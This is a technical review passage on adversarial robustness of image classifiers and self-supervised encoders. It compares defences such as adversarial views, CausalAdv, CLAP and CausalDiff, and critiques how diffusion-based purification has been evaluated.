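Suppose each image has 10,000 possible edits, and one of them moves the representation by 1 while the others don't change it. The average squared disagreement is then 0.0001, but an attacker who finds the bad edit for each image can fool the classifier on every image. A test on 1,000 random pairs would find no failures about nine times out of ten.

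*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes one way a network could acquire such rare failures. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which forces the features' directions to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

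Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more sharing were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced the sharing. In a ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. The activations of adversarially trained networks were easier to break down into a few separate features. The experiments support sharing as one cause of adversarial examples, but they don't show how much of the vulnerability of real networks it explains.

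### Conditions for a robust radius

A guarantee for a single image needs three things: a margin between the classes, a limit on how fast the encoder's output changes, and a limit that also holds off the data manifold. Let $m$ be the distance from $g(x)$ to the nearest representation that the classifier puts in a different class. Suppose also that

$$\|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

for every perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may use, whether or not $f$ could produce the result. The classifier then keeps its answer as long as $\|\delta\| < m/L$.

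The margin $m$ depends on how much the encoder shrinks distances between contents. If the nearest content with a different label is at distance $m_c$, and the function $h$ from content to representation multiplies every distance by at least $a$, then $m$ is at least $a\,m_c$ and the radius is at least $a\,m_c/L$. This assumes that every encoder output corresponds to some content. Block identification puts no limit on $a$ or $L$.

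In the example with faint content, any encoder that returns $c$ must have $L \ge 100$, so better training can't solve the problem. It could in the example with the unused third number, where replacing the encoder with $x_1$ reduces $L$ from about 100 to 1 and makes the radius about 100 times as large. More generally, if two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, no classifier can classify both correctly and guarantee a radius of more than $d/2$ around each.

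For photographs, the guarantee requires a small $L$. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, so with a margin of 1, the guarantee covers such perturbations only if $L$ is below 0.57.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, bound the average loss instead of finding a radius for each image. Their loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ resembles InfoNCE, but the second view is the worst perturbation of the first. If the classifier's loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the representation, and representations have length 1, then the attack raises the classifier's average loss by at most

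$$K\sqrt{2 - 2\tau\big(\ln(M + 1) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big)},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $M$ the number of negatives. The theorem replaces the average over random views with a worst case for each image, which is what the earlier alignment losses lacked.

However, the bound tightens slowly. With $\tau = 0.5$, a value of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ that is 0.1 above the point where the bound reaches zero still allows the classifier's loss to rise by $0.32K$. If $K$ is 10, the loss can rise by 3.2. For comparison, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Engineers also can't compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ exactly. They estimate it with an attack that may miss the worst perturbation, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

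Liu and colleagues also show that reconstructing images well is not enough to make a classifier robust. They construct an autoencoder that reproduces clean images perfectly and attacked images almost perfectly, followed by a classifier with a very high loss under attack. The classifier gives the correct label a high probability at each clean image and a low probability very close to it, which is another case of behaviour that the data do not determine.

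### Encoders trained with ordinary augmentations

Experiments suggest that trained encoders fall far short of these conditions. Most tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges each pixel value in the direction that increases the classifier's loss and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single such step. AutoAttack, a stronger standard test, combines four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

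In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025) tested SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses crops, colour distortion and blur. They trained a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10, froze it and added a linear classifier. Its accuracy was 86.65% on clean images, 0.13% under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255, and 0% at 8/255. They also tested EMP-SSL, which aligns many patches of each image instead of two views. Averaging the representations of 64 patches raised clean accuracy to 93.29%, but accuracy under attack was still no higher than 0.03%.

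Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) report much higher figures in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels, all using ResNet-50, and averaged each encoder's ImageNet accuracy over a range of attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% |
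| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% |

These averages are a poor guide to the worst case because they include universal perturbations, where the attacker must add the same pattern to every image. These did less damage than attacks tailored to each image, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one, but three of the seven had lower accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder. The advantage also largely disappeared when they used the encoders to detect or outline objects.

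They compared BYOL encoders trained with different augmentations. Under tailored attacks, BYOL lost 60% of its accuracy when trained without colour distortion, 60% with only crops and colour distortion, and 56% with the full set of augmentations. The choice of augmentations mattered somewhat more under universal attacks, where the loss was 39% with the full set, compared with 46% and 48% for the other two versions. The small difference under tailored attacks contrasts with von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments, in which adding colour distortion to crops completely changed what the encoder stored.

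The objective doesn't determine robustness either. SimCLR and MoCoV3 both use InfoNCE, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Two earlier versions of MoCo lost 71% and 52% of their accuracy over all attacks, compared with 46% for MoCoV3. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to extra network layers used during training and to larger batches, neither of which appears in the theorems about content.

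The classifier on top of the encoder also affects robustness. On CIFAR-10, Çağatan and colleagues compared how far an FGSM attack turned the vector of class scores with how far it turned the representation. With a frozen encoder, accuracy tended to fall most in models whose scores turned much further than their representations. SwAV's scores turned 3.1 times as far as its representation, and it lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR's turned 1.5 times as far, and it lost 58%. When they trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 instead, SwAV lost only 17%. But the comparison covers eight models under a weak attack, and iterated attacks might exploit the encoder more.

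### Adversarial examples as views

An obvious remedy is to include the attack among the augmentations. For each augmented image, the engineer runs PGD to find a small perturbation that pushes the representation away from the original, then trains the encoder to give both versions the same representation. This requires no labels, makes the perturbation part of style, and constrains how the encoder behaves off the data manifold. It also replaces random views with the worst ones PGD can find.

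Aligning perturbed views of an image can't solve the problem of faint content. If $x = (0.01c, s)$, where $c$ is content and $s$ is style, and perturbations are limited to 0.01, the views of one image can have any content between $c - 1$ and $c + 1$. Aligning them teaches the encoder to discard $c$.

The same reasoning shows why the identifiability theorems don't carry over. They assume that the possible images form a region without gaps, so a chain of images, each within the attacker's limit of the last, can connect a 1 to a 7. An encoder that gave every image the same representation as all its small perturbations would therefore give the 1 and the 7 the same representation. Perfect alignment would make the encoder constant, which rules out high entropy. Training has to trade alignment against entropy, unless the classes are far enough apart for the encoder to change only in the gaps between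 them.

Ghofrani and Jamshidi tried this remedy with 5-step PGD and a limit of 8/255. They also compared two ways of training the linear classifier on the frozen encoder, one with clean images and one with adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack.

| Encoder | Views | Classifier trained on | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Ordinary | Clean images | 86.65% | 0.13% | 0% |
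| SimCLR | Adversarial | Clean images | 84.24% | 25.68% | 1.97% |
| SimCLR | Adversarial | Adversarial examples | 72.86% | 47.98% | 16.81% |
| EMP-SSL, 16 crops | Adversarial | Clean images | 80.72% | 33.62% | 8.95% |
| EMP-SSL, 16 crops | Adversarial | Adversarial examples | 76.55% | 53.30% | 28.49% |

Adversarial views clearly helped, but at 8/255 most of the gain came from also training the classifier on adversarial examples. This fits the formula for the radius, since the classifier determines the margin. The extra robustness reduced clean accuracy by around 10 points or more.

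They then used a faster form of adversarial training, which computes the perturbation and the network update in one pass. This cut the training time of the EMP-SSL encoder from 530 to 97 minutes and raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 to 33.34%. Accuracy fell to 27.74% under AutoAttack, so the PGD figure was somewhat too high. For the slower version, the reported AutoAttack accuracy is 23.93% at 4/255 and 26.57% at 8/255. The 8/255 figure can't be the true worst case, because an attacker with the larger limit can still use every smaller perturbation.

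Ghofrani and Jamshidi suggest that more crops help because they vary style while preserving content, which makes the encoder focus on content. They didn't measure how much content or style the representations held. In their results, crops without adversarial perturbations give almost no robustness, so a focus on content can't be the whole explanation.

### CausalAdv

Some defences use content and style explicitly. Zhang and colleagues built CausalAdv (2021) on a causal graph in which content and style are independent and only content affects the label. The attacker's perturbation depends on the image, the label and the classifier. From this graph they derive a training objective. Let $k$ be the classifier, $\delta^*$ the worst perturbation found for an image, $\hat s$ the estimated style and $q$ a second classifier that predicts the label from that style. With $\ell$ as the usual cross-entropy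 loss, training minimises the average of

$$\ell(k(x + \delta^*), y) + \gamma\,\ell(k(x), y) + \lambda\big[\ell(q(\hat s(x + \delta^*)), y) + \beta\,\ell(q(\hat s(x)), y)\big].$$

If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are zero, only the first term remains, which is standard adversarial training, where the classifier is trained on attacked images. A variant that replaces the label in the first term with the classifier's own prediction reduces in the same way to TRADES, another well-known form of adversarial training. The causal account adds the bracketed expression to these methods.

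The bracket is only loosely connected to style as defined here. CausalAdv estimates style from the directions of the network's representation that the main classifier doesn't use. This makes the estimates of content and style independent if the representation is Gaussian, but independence doesn't identify either one, as the rotation examples showed. The method uses no pairs, domains or other records that could separate them. It trains the second classifier to predict the label from the estimated style, on both clean and attacked images, so it doesn't discard style. Some of its benefit may come from adversarially training a second classifier on the same representation.

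Zhang and colleagues prove how the objective relates to the two older methods, and derive an upper bound that makes the style term practical to compute. They don't prove that the estimates equal the true content and style, or that any perturbation is harmless.

The measured gains are small. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and perturbations limited to 8/255, CausalAdv raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.92% with standard adversarial training to 54.44%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.56% to 80.42%. With a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.58% to 51.56%. The variant based on TRADES reached 54.09%, compared with 52.46% for TRADES.

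They also checked whether the defence was only hiding useful gradients from the attacker. Attacks with many steps did more damage than single-step attacks, and attacks with full access to the network did more than attacks without it, as expected if gradients are not hidden. An attack tailored to the CausalAdv objective lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%, while running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.05%.

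A later test gave much worse results. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 24.36% for the standard version of CausalAdv and 8.76% for the TRADES version, at the same limit of 8/255. The standard version's clean accuracy was only 70.22%, well below the original figure for a smaller network, so the tested model probably differed from the original. Without a test of the original trained networks, it isn't clear which set of results describes the method more fairly.

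In the same comparison, the causal model from *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* correctly classified 32.19% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 3.38% under AutoAttack.

### CLAP

CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions. It can classify a new image without training on labelled examples, by comparing the image's representation with those of the class names and choosing the closest. In *CLAP*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to remove style from CLIP's representations by editing text. They freeze CLIP and train a small network on top of its text encoder, using InfoNCE on pairs of descriptions such as "a realistic painting of a large red car" and "a realistic painting of a large car". They then attach the small network to the image encoder too.

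They use text because the block-identifiability theorem requires every style variable to change, and ordinary image edits don't change them all. Turning a photo into a sketch is hard to do with pixels but takes one word in a description. This is a sensible response, but the descriptions cover only size, colour, type of image and artistic style. They never mention scanner grain or faint pixel patterns, which a norm-bounded attacker would use.

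CLAP has no theorem of its own. The earlier result would apply only if the text edits varied every style variable and the small network worked equally well on images, and Cai and colleagues prove neither. Even if both held, the frozen image encoder would still react to small perturbations as before, and the small network could only partly correct its output.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets, with perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255). They used three attacks: FGSM, 20-step PGD and a 20-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W). The table shows average accuracy over the four datasets. A one-shot classifier learns from one labelled image per class.

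| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only | 63.5% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| CLAP, class names only | 65.8% | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| CLIP, one-shot | 42.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| CLAP, one-shot | 50.7% | 28.6% | 9.2% |

With only class names, the gains were between 1 and 2.3 points. On VLCS, one of the four collections, accuracy under PGD rose from 2.0% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy was 82.6%.

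The one-shot gain under PGD comes mostly from PACS, a seven-class dataset, where accuracy rose from 34.8% to 73.4%. On the same images, C&W reduced the CLAP classifier's accuracy to 27.0%. An attacker can use either attack, so the classifier's accuracy against a capable attacker is at most 27.0%, compared with at most 18.9% for CLIP. CLAP also raised clean one-shot accuracy on PACS by about 10 points, which may account for much of the remaining difference. Cai and colleagues did not test the method with AutoAttack.

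CLAP's benefits are clearer on images without adversarial perturbations. Its accuracy with class names was higher than CLIP's on all four datasets, and changed less when the wording of the text prompt changed.

### CausalDiff

CausalDiff reports the strongest results of the three. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can therefore generate images and estimate how plausible a given image is. An encoder first splits each image into content, which predicts the label, and style. The diffusion model then learns to reconstruct the image from both. With $I$ as mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, training aims to maximise

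$$I(x; c, s) + I(y; c) - I(c; s) - \lambda I(x; c, s).$$

The first term keeps information about the image, the second makes content predict the label, and the third stops content and style from sharing information. The last term limits how much detail content and style retain.

To classify an image, CausalDiff first purifies it, making small changes that render the image more likely under the diffusion model. It then searches for the content and style that best reconstruct the purified image, and predicts the label from the content alone.

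The proofs show that this objective follows from the assumed causal model and that the training loss bounds it. For identifiability, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about similar causal models. They prove nothing about the content that CausalDiff learns, and they do not derive a robust radius. The assumption that content and style are independent is also doubtful for photographs. Photographs of aeroplanes often include blue sky, so the term that rewards predicting the label could lead the encoder to store sky as content.

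A small simulation suggests that most of the gain in robustness comes from modelling how the data arise, and less from separating content from style. The simulated data had known content and style, and perturbations were measured by the largest change to any input. The smallest perturbation that flipped the label averaged 0.38 for an ordinary classifier, 5.30 for a causal model that stored content and style together, and 6.28 for a causal model that separated them.

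The reported robustness of 86.39% on CIFAR-10 is an average over three attacks. Two are versions of AutoAttack: one limits the change in each pixel value to 8/255, and the other limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.5. The third, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The table compares the full method with versions that omit one step, with the robust diffusion classifier (RDC), which was the best previous method in the comparison, and with a network adversarially trained under the 8/255 limit.

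| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% | 77.48% |
| Content inference without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% | 81.77% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
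| Adversarial training | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |

Against an attacker who can choose among the three attacks, CausalDiff's accuracy is at most 83.01%, not 86.39%. The tests used 512 images, so the margin of error is about 3 points. Adding content inference to purification raised accuracy from 74.61% to 83.01% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so inferring content does seem to help. But at that limit, purification with an ordinary classifier did better than content inference alone. On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff reached 56.25% under attack, slightly above RDC's 53.12%, but its clean accuracy was only 65.62%, compared with RDC's 80.47%.

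The main doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. Purification and the search for content both involve many steps and random noise, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. Many evaluations of purification used a shortcut called BPDA, which doesn't need the defence's gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions the common belief that BPDA is the strongest adaptive attack. CausalDiff's results support this criticism, since its accuracy was 88.48% under BPDA but 83.01% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues computed gradients through the whole pipeline for AutoAttack, but they report averaging over the defence's randomness, with 20 random runs, only for BPDA.

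Later work has lowered confidence in diffusion-based purification generally. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which the accuracy of purification under attack fell to 16.8% once the testers controlled the randomness. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis found that earlier evaluations had computed inconsistent gradients and that the claimed robustness collapsed when this error was corrected. Kassis concludes that current purification is "not a viable defense against adversarial examples".

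DiffBreak also includes a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across the image instead of adding fine noise. These changes resemble natural variation, so a diffusion model is unlikely to remove them. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purification methods had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, while two newer ones remained substantially more robust. The attack is designed to keep the image looking similar to a human viewer and doesn't set a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with the figures at 8/255.

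There seems to be no published test of CausalDiff itself under these newer attacks. A low-frequency attack would be especially useful because it could separate the effects of the method's two steps. Purification would probably leave smooth changes of colour or lighting in place, but a classifier that had isolated the content should ignore them.
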